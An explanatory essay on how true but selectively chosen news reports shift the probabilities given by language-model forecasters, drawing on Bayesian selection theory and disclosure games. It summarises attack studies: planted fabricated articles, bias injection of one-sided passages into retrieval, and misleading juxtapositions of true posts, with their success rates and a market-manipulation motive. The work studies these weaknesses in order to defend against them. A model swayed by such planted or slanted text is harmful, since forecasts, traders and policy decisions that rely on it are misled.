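# True but slanted evidence: how it moves language-model forecasts and why fact-checking misses it

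## True statements that mislead, and the forecasting systems that read them

Language models now forecast elections, share prices and football results, largely by reading the news. These systems, called retrieval-augmented forecasters, search a body of text, read what they find and state a probability for a future event. The best of them have roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026 by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. But because these systems base their forecasts on the text they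 find, someone can shift a forecast without publishing anything false.

In an invented case, a city is building a tram line, and on 10 May someone asks a forecaster whether it will open to passengers before 1 July. A search turns up three accurate reports. The builder laid the last rail in March, two weeks ahead of schedule. The transport minister told a radio station that she would ride the first tram in June if the safety trial went well. The bus company that covers the route has stopped selling season tickets. A reader who saw only these reports might put the chance of opening in time at 85%. However, the tram failed its safety trial on 28 April, the manufacturer does not expect to deliver new brakes before late June, and the bus company stops selling season tickets every spring. A reader who also knew these facts would put the chance at about 10%.

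The three reports are slanted evidence, meaning a set of true statements chosen, worded or arranged so that a reader draws a conclusion the full record does not support. A passage, as used here, is one piece of retrieved text, such as an article, a post or part of either. The pool is every true report on the question that the reader could have seen, including the ones about the brakes. The selection rule is the procedure, honest or not, that determines which reports from the pool reach the reader.

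### Fabrication, half-truth and paltering

A fabrication reports an event, figure or quotation that is not real. An article claiming that the tram had passed its trial would be a fabrication, and a call to the ministry would expose it. Much of the research on attacking forecasters studies fabrication. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, and Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, both planted invented news articles where a forecaster would search. Zhang and Stadie also tried genuine articles with a single fact altered. These count as fabrication here because the altered fact is false, though they can look like slant because nearly every sentence in them is true.

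A half-truth is a true statement that misleads by leaving something out, like the line about season tickets. The term describes the statement, regardless of who made it or why, whereas paltering is something a person does. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, break a lie into three parts: the speaker means to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener ends up believing something untrue. A palter has the same intent and effect but contains no false words. Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, gives the example of saying that he recently reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship, without adding that 10% of the pairs get that far or that he usually does worse.

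Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, stress that the palterer actively says something. They imagine a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate but wants her to think there are others. Telling her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews is paltering, because both facts are true. Claiming that three other people could have the job would be a lie by commission. Keeping quiet when she remarks that there must be plenty of others would be a lie by omission. News is closer to paltering than to silence, since an article about the last rail asserts something even when it leaves out the brakes.

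Schauer and Zeckhauser conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies because palters are harder to catch, easier to deny and punished less severely, and because there may be many ways to palter about a fact but only one or two ways to lie about it. They have no count to support this, but the incentives they describe are plausible. They also think paltering partly limits itself, because listeners grow wary as it spreads, as buyers have with used-car dealers, and gossip gives repeat offenders a bad name. Language models may not be very wary. Lu and Zhang labelled the same invented articles as the work of major wire services, obscure sites and outlets common in their archive, and the forecast moved by about 0.21 under each label. They ran that test on a small open model, so it is weak evidence of how the largest models treat a source's reputation.

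Evidence can be slanted without anyone intending to mislead. Schauer and Zeckhauser treat paltering as intentional, although they later allow for "negligent or innocent palters" who deserve gentler treatment. Intent matters for blame, but the probability moves just as far whether an editor ran out of space or a publisher had a bet on the outcome. The "so that" in the definition of slanted evidence therefore refers to a result. Even an honest selection rule, such as a search engine's preference for recent stories, can produce slanted evidence.

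Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a real case in which true reports misled a forecaster, though as far as anyone knows nobody intended them to. The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecaster lowered its probability to 0.05 after reading that attempts at renaming usually fail. It then raised it to 0.65 after reading true reports that the President had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. Neither report was much evidence about WorldAtlas, whose maps are static images that someone has to edit by hand. Only one of the five runs took this into account, and it finished at 0.28. The average of the five was 0.57, and the answer turned out to be no.

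A wrong forecast does not by itself prove that the evidence was slanted, because events with a 20% chance still happen one time in five. Testing for slant requires comparing what the reader concluded with what the whole pool of evidence supported when the forecast was made.

Writers can slant true material in several ways. The simplest is to select favourable reports, for example by passing on the story about the last rail but not the one about the failed trial, which would have lowered the probability again. They can quote experts from only one side, say three engineers who admire the line and nobody who ran the trial. Within a single article, they can put the early completion of the tracks in the headline and the failed trial in the eleventh paragraph. They can leave out context that readers need to judge how much a fact matters, such as the fact that tickets go off sale every spring. Finally,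 they can place true fragments side by side so that readers infer a link nobody stated. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, call this "lying with truth". In one of their cases, a model read posts that placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later posts that reported his death, and it concluded that he had been the first victim.

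### From a question to a probability

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues set out the basic sequence for these systems: write search queries, rank the results, filter them for relevance, summarise what is left, sample several forecasts and combine them. In Murphy's more recent system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the model works through a loop of up to ten steps and chooses what to do next at each one. Slant can enter or grow at nearly every stage.

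The forecaster starts with the question, the rules for settling it and a date. It then writes a search query, and the wording affects what it finds. A search for the tram's opening date will tend to find announcements, while a search for the safety trial will find the failure. After each step, Murphy's system updates a short record of its probability, confidence level, main evidence for and against, and open questions, which helps it write the next query. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that also lets each query depend on earlier results. It forecasts better than versions with a fixed set of queries. But a slanted first page can steer the rest of the research. A model that has just read that the tracks were finished early may search for ticket prices when it should search for test results.

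In the next step, ranking, each search in Murphy's system returns up to ten results as short snippets, and the model uses them to decide which full pages to open. A headline or opening sentence in a snippet therefore serves both as evidence and as a reason to open the page.

Forecasting systems that search more widely are more likely to find misleading articles. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two systems in production use, the AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, and let them search an archive containing one fabricated article per question. At least one of the AIA system's ten agents found the article in 88% of runs, and at least one of the xAI system's eight parallel runs found it 90% of the time, compared with 17% for a forecaster that searched once. Search engines rank text by how well it matches the query, so a true but slanted article should be just as easy to find. A wider search is also more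 likely to find reports of the facts that a slanted article omits, but it offers no such benefit against a fabrication that nobody has yet denied.

In the 2024 design, a model then scores each article for relevance and discards the low-scoring ones. Lu and Zhang used a scale from 1 to 6. Their invented articles, which they had written with the question in mind, averaged 5.8, while ordinary news averaged 3.4. Invented articles made up 41% of the documents that passed a looser cut-off and 74% of those that passed a stricter one. Relevance is also a poor guide to balance. An upbeat feature about this tram line would probably score higher than a survey of how often new tram lines open late, though the survey may well be more useful.

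An accurate article can become misleading when a forecasting system summarizes it. In Murphy's system, a second, cheaper model reads the chosen pages and returns the facts specified in the main model's request. In a side experiment, a similar step cut raw search results from an average of 7,571 characters to 798. A cut of that size has to leave something out, and a conditional clause is easy to lose. For example, "She would ride the first tram in June if the safety trial went well" becomes "the minister expects to ride the tram in June". The radio station reported her correctly, but the main model works from the summary, which doesn't show that her forecast depended on a condition that has already failed.

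The model then weighs the evidence it has and gives a probability. Zhang and Stadie point out that the task does not require it to check any of that evidence. Checking each report would do little against slant anyway, since the reports are true and would pass. It would help to ask what else the pool contains.

Single runs are erratic, so these systems forecast several times and combine the answers. The 2024 design takes the median, while Murphy's system, which uses five runs, often takes the plain average. Murphy proves that the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the runs. Averaging reduces this error only when the runs' errors differ, so it doesn't help if all five runs use the same three favorable reports and make the same mistake.

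The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements among the other agents and runs extra searches to settle them. This should help when one agent has found the failed trial and the rest have not, but if none of them has found it, there may be no disagreement to detect. A final correction then moves the forecast away from 0.5, because language models' forecasts are too close to it; Alur and colleagues describe a model giving 0.6 for events whose true probability is 0.85. The correction usually improves accuracy, but it can also enlarge the effect of slanted evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that it multiplies the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.5. If slanted evidence raises a forecast from 0.55 to 0.70, the corrected forecasts are 0.57 and 0.78, so the effect of the slant grows from 0.15 to 0.21.

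### What a shifted probability costs, and whom it pays

Forecasters usually keep score with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose that slanted reports lift the tram forecast from 0.10 to 0.30 and the line does not open in time:

(0.10 − 0)² = 0.01, but (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.

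The probability shift, meaning the forecast with the added material minus the forecast without it, is +0.20.

On ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, with the market price withheld, search improved the score of Alur and colleagues' system from 0.116 to 0.085. Few operators would give up that improvement to avoid slanted evidence.

The Brier score is a poor way to detect tampering with a forecast. If an event has probability q, the expected score of a forecast p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². For the tram, with q at 0.10, the first term is 0.09, and no forecaster can avoid it. Shifting the forecast from 0.10 to 0.30 adds only 0.04. If the line did open on time, the shifted forecast would get the better (lower) score, 0.49 against 0.81. Zhang and Stadie saw the same problem with their fabricated articles. The forecaster was right more often when the attacker's guess was right and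 less often when the guess was wrong, and its average accuracy barely changed.

An attacker can benefit from moving a forecast only part of the way, whereas corrupting an ordinary factual answer requires getting the model to state a particular wrong thing. Lu and Zhang reckon that a shift of 0.2 in a probability is already valuable to a market manipulator or to someone trying to sway a policy. On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if the tram opens in time costs about 10 cents when traders think the chance is 10%. If forecasting systems raise their estimates to 30% and enough traders follow them, anyone who bought at 10 cents can sell at close to 30 cents before the outcome is known. Automated traders of this kind exist. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven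 months, and Alexander believed him.

Decisions that depend on a threshold are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a city will renew its summer bus contract only if the chance of the tram opening in time is below 25%. It would renew at 10% but not at 30%. If the tram then opened late, passengers would have neither a tram nor a bus in July, even though both forecasts made a late opening the more likely outcome.

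## Why one-sided selection of true reports shifts a probability

The three tram reports were true, and each was some evidence that the line would open in time. A careful reader could weigh them without making an arithmetic error and still estimate an 85% chance of that, when the full record supported about 10%. The reader's mistake would be treating the reports as if nobody had selected them.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The rule is then one multiplication:

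odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the event will happen than if it will not. Updating on the observation multiplies the odds of the event by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes an addition, measured in nats. A ratio of 1.5 adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats.

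Someone who finds a favourable report on a news page learns both that the report is true and that a publisher chose to show it. The full observation is therefore "the publisher showed me this report", not just "this report is true". The two can have very different likelihood ratios, because the probability of being shown the report depends on the publisher's selection rule.

### Five favourable reports on a bill

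Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing, judging by similar past bills. The pool holds 20 true reports about it. Each report is favourable with probability 0.6 if the bill will pass and 0.4 if it will not, independently of the others. Even a bill that will fail will therefore have about eight favourable reports.

One reader draws five reports at random, and all five are favourable. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, about 7.6. This raises the odds from 0.43 to 3.25 and the forecast from 30% to 76%.

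A second reader gets five favourable reports from a publisher who wants the bill to look likely. The publisher has room for five, prints five favourable ones whenever the pool contains them, and otherwise prints nothing. The reader should now ask how probable it was that the pool contained at least five. If the bill will pass, the probability is 0.9997. If it will not, the probability is 0.949. The likelihood ratio is

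0.9997 / 0.949 ≈ 1.05,

and the forecast moves from 30% to 31%. The two readers may be holding the same five reports, word for word, but the first has gained 2.03 nats of evidence and the second 0.05.

If the second reader makes the first reader's calculation and forecasts 76%, the forecast is much too high, because bills that get this treatment pass about 31% of the time. Its expected Brier score is about 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

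A reader who knows the rule also learns something when the publisher prints nothing. This happens in fewer than 4% of cases, and the bill fails in nearly all of them, so the reader should then put its chance of passing at about 0.3%. Averaged over all cases, with and without a printed report, the reader's forecast is still exactly 30%. No selection rule can shift the forecasts of readers who know it in a predictable direction, so a publisher with an interest in the outcome can reliably sway only readers who don't know the rule or don't think about it.

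Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a "clever arguer" selling a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The seller may make only true statements but can leave some out. The seller points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Yudkowsky asks whether the buyer must raise their estimate with every such sign. In a summary of the essay, MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, answers that the buyer must also consider what the seller could have mentioned but did not. In the bill example, the omitted evidence is the 15 reports that the publisher left out.

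Selected reports can still have value as evidence. That value depends on how hard they would have been to find if the bill were going to fail, and therefore on how many reports the publisher had to choose from. The table varies only that number and keeps the publisher and the five favourable reports the same.

| Reports in the pool | Chance of at least five favourable, if the bill will pass | The same chance, if it will fail | Likelihood ratio | Correct forecast |
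|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 7.59 | 76% |
| 8 | 59% | 17% | 3.42 | 59% |
| 10 | 83% | 37% | 2.27 | 49% |
| 15 | 99% | 78% | 1.27 | 35% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 94.9% | 1.05 | 31% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 1.00 | 30% |

With only five reports in the pool, the publisher has nothing to leave out and the first reader's arithmetic is right. With 30, a publisher can nearly always find five favourable reports, so finding them means nothing. A publisher who has to meet a harder target gives more away. If the rule were to print 12 favourable reports whenever the pool of 20 contained them, seeing all 12 would justify a forecast of 82%, because a failing bill has that many less than 6% of the time. (Multiplying 12 ratios of 1.5 would give 98%, which is still too high.)

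Alexander's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) illustrates the point about large pools. It opens with true stories about heart doctors who performed unnecessary operations for money: a Maryland cardiologist with more than 500, a Californian with several hundred, and eleven cardiologists in Kentucky. The stories lead a reader to suspect that something is wrong with the whole profession, but a specialty no worse than the others could supply just as many. If one doctor in a thousand did such things in every specialty, a specialty with 20,000 members would supply 20 true stories, enough for a very long article. The robbers in the title come from an even larger pool, a country of more than a billion people, which can supply many true stories about robbers even if its robbery rate is low.

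In practice, readers aren't told how the reports were selected, but even a small suspicion of one-sided selection can lower the correct forecast substantially. Suppose the reader of the five favourable reports thinks there is a 90% chance that someone drew them at random from the 20 and a 10% chance that the one-sided publisher picked them. The correct forecast is then 41%, not 76%. A random draw rarely yields five favourable reports out of five, but the publisher almost always does, so seeing them raises the probability that the publisher picked them from 10% to about 78%. Even a reader who initially gives the publisher only a 1% chance should forecast about 66%.

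These figures depend on knowing how often ordinary reports are favourable and on treating the reports as independent. News outlets copy one another, so five real articles may contain only as much information as one or two independent ones. The 76% can therefore be too high even without selection.

### Monty Hall and the rule behind a message

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, reveals a goat and offers a switch to door 2. If the contestant had learned only that door 3 hides a goat, the car would be equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2. But the host never opens the contestant's door or the door with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and if he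 has no preference he opens door 3 half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so switching wins two times in three.

If the host chose doors differently, the contestant could see the same goat behind door 3 but have different odds. If he opens door 3 whenever the rules let him, switching wins half the time. If he opens door 3 only when the rules force him to, the car must be behind door 2.

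Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain such puzzles by distinguishing two lists of possibilities. The "naive" list contains the ways the world might be, here the three possible locations of the car. The "sophisticated" list contains each of these paired with each message the host might send in that case. Ruling out possibilities gives the right answer on the sophisticated list but often not on the naive one. Bayes' rule itself is sound, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), which builds on their work, attributes the wrong answers to using a list too simple to represent how the message arose.

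Grünwald and Halpern also examine when the naive calculation is safe. The probability of receiving a given message must be the same in every state of the world in which that message is true, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. In the bill example, suppose the message is that reports 3, 7, 8, 12 and 15 are favourable. A reader who draws five report numbers from a hat is equally likely to pick those five whatever the other reports contain, so the condition holds and 76% is right. A publisher who picks five at random from the favourable reports breaks the condition. If those five are the only favourable reports, the publisher is certain to print them. If all 20 are favourable, those five are one of 15,504 equally likely selections. Among the states in which the message is true, the publisher is therefore less likely to send it when more reports are favourable. Accounting for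 this lowers the likelihood ratio from 7.6 to 1.05.

The condition is rarely met. Grünwald and Halpern prove that it is guaranteed only when no two possible messages can be true at once, and two news stories about a bill can almost always both be true. They also discuss a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), which implies that a reader can't tell from the messages alone whether the condition holds, however many they collect. The suspicious reader of the five reports got around this limit only by knowing in advance how often a random report is favourable. A forecaster who doesn't know what tram coverage normally looks like can't do the same, even after reading a hundred articles about the tram.

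However, Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure that always satisfies the condition. Someone chooses which instrument to read, without regard to the state of the world, and then reports whatever it shows. An outlet follows this procedure if it promises in January to publish the result of the tram's safety trial, good or bad, and its report deserves full weight. The same report deserves less weight if the outlet decides after the trial whether the result is worth a story.

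### What silence can reveal

Readers who know that a publisher is selective might defend themselves by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain assumptions this defence makes selection pointless.

Suppose that the publisher of reports on the bill has unlimited space, and that everyone knows the pool holds 20 reports and the publisher wants the bill to look likely. A publisher with 20 favourable reports will print them all, since that sets the bill apart from every bill with fewer. A publisher with 19 then has no reason to hold any back, because a reader who sees 18 will assume that there are only 18. The same reasoning, which economists call unravelling, applies at 18, at 17 and so on down. A reader who sees five favourable reports therefore concludes that the other 15 are unfavourable. The likelihood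 ratio is 1.5⁵/1.5¹⁵, about 0.017, and the forecast falls to 0.7%. The same five true reports have now led to forecasts of 76%, 31% and 0.7% under three different selection rules.

The unravelling argument assumes that the publisher can prove any true claim and that readers can tell what the publisher might have shown. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), reviewing later work, notes that unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the publisher has and the publisher cannot prove having no more. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the pool held five reports or 20, and that the publisher printed every favourable one. Five favourable reports out of five would greatly raise the forecast for the bill, while five out of 20 would greatly lower it. Because the reader can't tell whether the publisher withheld 15 unfavourable reports or had none, the two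 possibilities nearly cancel, and the forecast is 29%, about where it started.

Readers of open news are nearly always in that position. They don't know how many reporters covered the tram's trial, and an outlet cannot easily prove that it knows nothing more. They often can't tell which way a publisher leans, so they don't know which missing reports should make them suspicious. Reports can also be missing for innocent reasons. Enke, whose experiments are described below, points out that one rarely reads a headline such as "No terror attack in Afghanistan today", because outlets report events and skip non-events. A retrieval-augmented forecaster may also miss a report only because its query used the wrong words, so it would often be wrong if it treated every missing report as bad news.

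People also infer less from silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information and receivers had to act on what they were told. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers to be more credulous withheld more. Readers of open news rarely get such feedback, because someone who never hears of the failed trial may put a late opening down to bad luck.

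### How people read selected evidence

Jin and colleagues' receivers had to guess at a sender's motives, so they may have misjudged the sender or not thought about the missing information at all. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed the guesswork by having a computer select what participants saw, under a rule he explained to them in advance.

Participants at a laboratory in Bonn earned money for estimating the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the guessed side of 100, adding random ones from the other side only if there were fewer than three. A participant who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that each number still missing was 50, 70 or 90, and so 70 on average. Before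 starting, participants had to answer questions that checked their understanding of the rule.

In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting each of the two missing numbers as 70 lowers the estimate to 110. A control group of 38 people received the same information, but the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number. Their median answer was 110. Among the 74 people who had to remember the missing numbers themselves, the median was 120.

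Enke measured the error on a scale from 0, for a correct inference, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. Across eight tasks, selection moved people between 0.4 and 0.6 of the way along this scale. But among participants who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected properly or ignored the missing numbers altogether. The neglect also reduced participants' expected earnings from the estimates, which were €6.33 with selection and €10.32 without.

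Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that people who had passed a test on the rule still ignored it because the missing numbers never came to mind, not because the correction was too hard. When the computer left numbers out at random, so that there was no selection to correct for, many people still averaged what they could see. People neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to add up, although the correction was no harder. An on-screen prompt to remember the numbers they could not see cut the neglect by about half. Feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce it, whereas Jin and colleagues found that repeated feedback did. The two experiments differ in several ways, so they don't settle how much experience helps.

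The mistake also appears when people learn from others' results. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of it in an investment game. It was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. A plausible reason is that skilled investors turn down bad projects, so the projects that others see look better than projects in general.

### A model of selective sharing

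The calculations so far involve one batch of reports and one reader, but a campaign can continue for years while honest evidence also reaches the public. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, set up by American cigarette companies, sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to find out how much such a campaign could achieve.

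In their model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, working, say, 55% of the time, but nobody knows this at first. In each round, every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it a set number of times. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no trials. They start out leaning towards A, listen to some of the scientists, and update their beliefs in the same way. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policy makers only those that favour A. All the results are genuine, and the scientists don't know about the propagandist.

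Under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% sure that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain of A. Without the propagandist, the policy makers usually ended up with accurate beliefs, a little behind the scientists. (These comparisons leave out runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer, at most about a tenth of the total.)

The propagandist relies on honest studies that mislead by chance. If a scientist tries B ten times and its true success rate is 55%, B will succeed fewer than five times in about 26% of such studies. If 20 scientists each run one study a round, about five of the studies will be misleading. The proportion falls to about 13% in studies of 100 trials and to less than 0.1% in studies of 1,000. Weatherall and colleagues found that larger studies, or a bigger gap between the treatments, left the propagandist with little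 to share. Policy makers who listened to more of the scientists were also harder to mislead. But adding scientists while each policy maker listened to the same number often made matters worse, because the policy makers saw only the new scientists' misleading results, which the propagandist passed on.

This matters for forecasting because much of the news about a pending event resembles the small studies. A single poll, a hint from one legislator or a day's price movement is weak evidence that fairly often points the wrong way. A selective publisher has plenty to choose from when a question attracts hundreds of such items, but much less when there are a few decisive documents, such as the result of a safety trial, and the forecaster finds them.

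The policy makers that Weatherall and colleagues call rational are rational only in the naive sense that Grünwald and Halpern criticize, because they treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample. A policy maker who knew that the propagandist would never pass on a success for B would give its results far less weight. Some of the effect also comes from double counting, because a policy maker can get the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. The model is best read as showing how far selection can mislead people who don't think about it, which the laboratory experiments suggest is common.

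In another version, a well-meaning journalist replaced the propagandist as the policy makers' only source. Each round, the journalist passed on one result for each side, using one from an earlier round if a side had nothing new. This slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment, because an even selection hides the fact that one side has more reports. In the bill example, if the pool contains 12 favourable reports and eight unfavourable ones, a reader who sees all 20 should forecast 68%, but a reader who sees five from each side and counts them as a fair sample will stay at 30%. Using rival advocates, a possible remedy for slant, has the same problem if each side gets equal space.

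### Whether language models correct for selection

A limited literature search found no study that directly tests whether language models account for how reports were selected when estimating a probability from them. Several papers address closely related questions.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep that the host can't tell from the other one. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another that hides a sheep, at random if he has a choice, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one. If the golden sheep is behind the contestant's door, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep. If the car is there, he had an even chance of revealing the golden one. Staying therefore wins two times in three.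 A model will get this right if it works through the host's rule, but not if it recites the famous advice to switch. Unlike a forecasting question, the puzzle states the rule and makes plain that it matters.

Studies of how models revise their beliefs have had mixed results. *Martingale Score* (2025) cites work in which models followed Bayes' rule after seeing many coin flips, even from a biased starting point, and other work in which they did not follow it when learning a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) found that models consistently gave older evidence too little weight, but that their prediction errors came mainly from wrong assumptions about how the data arose rather than from faulty updating. Ignoring selection would be an error of that kind, because it means treating a curated set of reports as a random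 one. *Discounted Bayesian Filters* did not test curated evidence, though, so its findings are only a reason to suspect that models make this error.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues on conceptual grounds that models take too little account of how their information was sampled. One of its hypothetical examples is an election in which twice as much material, both praise and criticism, is available about the governing party as about the opposition. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares models with exact calculations on a related error, double counting, which strengthened the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

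Current models can almost certainly do the arithmetic of the bill example when told the publisher's rule. It is less clear whether a model that has just read five news articles will consider, unprompted, how they were selected. Enke's participants could state the rule too, but many of them still ignored the numbers that were not on the screen. A direct test could give a model the five favourable reports and the facts about the pool, and vary only the stated selection rule. A model that corrects for selection should answer about 76% for a random draw, 31% for the publisher with room for five, and less than 1% for the publisher who prints every favourable report. A second version could mention the publisher's habits in passing, several articles earlier, and check whether the answers still differ.

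One cannot tell from the size of a probability shift whether the model made a mistake without knowing the selection rule. If one-sided reports raise a forecast from 30% to 49%, the model may have ignored selection, or it may have correctly inferred that the publisher had only ten reports to choose from.

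## One-sided passages and expert quotes in the retrieved text

In the bill example, the publisher decided everything the reader saw. A retrieval-augmented forecaster runs its own searches, so someone who publishes only favourable reports can't stop it from finding unfavourable ones elsewhere. But the model usually reads only the few passages that rank highest for its query, so each new passage that ranks highly displaces another. This crowding out happens even if the new text never contradicts or mentions the old text.

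Suppose a search about the bill returns five reports, one favourable and four unfavourable. A reader who treats them as a fair sample will lower the forecast from 30% to 11%. Someone then publishes five more favourable reports, all true. The forecast would be 49% if the reader saw all ten, but 76% if the search still returned only five and they were all new. The extra 27 points come entirely from losing the old reports. Losing them also hides the disagreement, which might have prompted the reader to search further.

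### Epistemic Bias Injection

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, measured how easily added text can slant a language model's answers. The title is their name for planting factually correct passages that all favour one side of an open question. They used 452 controversial questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages, about ten per question. For each question, a search tool picked the five most relevant passages and a language model wrote an answer from them. Wu and Saxena then added one, five or ten passages that leaned the same way, assuming an attacker who could neither see nor change the existing pages.

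When five passages were added, more than 90% of them reached the top five, even though they made up only about a third of the passages on the question. Other text filled less than 10% of those places on average. The system's score for retrieving relevant Wikipedia pages was 0.64 before any passages were added, and fell by 15% to 98% depending on how many were added. The added passages probably ranked high partly because they dealt only with the question, while an encyclopedia page covers much else. Wu and Saxena also cite earlier findings that search tools of this kind tend to favour text written by language models.

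To measure which way a text leans, they devised a polarization score. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wu and Saxena take several passages with different views on one question and find the direction in which their embeddings differ most. Because the topic stays the same, they argue, this direction mainly reflects whether a passage is for or against. If u is that direction, with length 1, and E(d) is the embedding of passage d, then

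polarization score of d = u · E(d),

which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. If they had only two, and u were (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 and one at (−0.8, 0.6) would score −0.28. The gap between them shows how far apart the two passages are on the question. Which side gets the higher scores is arbitrary.

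Wu and Saxena checked the score on 350 passages about 50 questions by having GPT-5.2 rate how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition. The score's ranking and GPT-5.2's ranking had an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The score therefore seems to capture lean fairly well, at least as another language model rates it.

Without added passages, the answers had lean scores close to those of the passages they drew on, so their lean came mostly from those passages. Adding one-sided passages shifted the answers toward the side those passages favored, and adding more shifted them further.

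The same passages shifted the answers of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by similar amounts, even though the prompt included an instruction to think critically about them. GPT-4.1 was no more resistant than the other two, despite being much larger. All three models are now old, and the result may not hold for those used in current forecasting systems.

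The attack worked less well on narrower questions. On the Wikipedia questions, 86% to 88% of the added passages both outranked the existing ones and leaned clearly to one side. On a set of Reddit discussions, only 44% to 50% did, partly because a nearly settled question leaves little room for a different slant. Forecasting questions fall somewhere in between, because a question such as whether the tram opens before 1 July has a single answer, but true evidence can support either side until the answer is known.

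The polarization score can't be converted into a probability. In one of Wu and Saxena's examples, a model asked about the safety of the HPV vaccine for adolescents first described an established safety record. After the attack, it still called the vaccine generally safe but added that some experts were concerned about reports of persistent fatigue. The second answer is less favorable to the vaccine, but after reading either one, a forecaster might give the same probability that a regulator would withdraw the vaccine this year.

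It is also uncertain how much of the added text was true. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote the passages, and Wu and Saxena only instructed it to be factual. An automatic fact-checker flagged no more problems in them than in the genuine pages, but models of that size do invent details. The experiment is best read as a test of one-sided text that looks accurate but may be partly fabricated.

Repeating one fact may be enough to crowd out the other side. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to one piece of evidence repeated in different words than to several independent sources, and that passages placed earlier counted for more. If five articles about the bill all paraphrase one favourable report, a model should count them as one report and raise its forecast from 30% to 39%. If it counted them separately, it would reach 76%.

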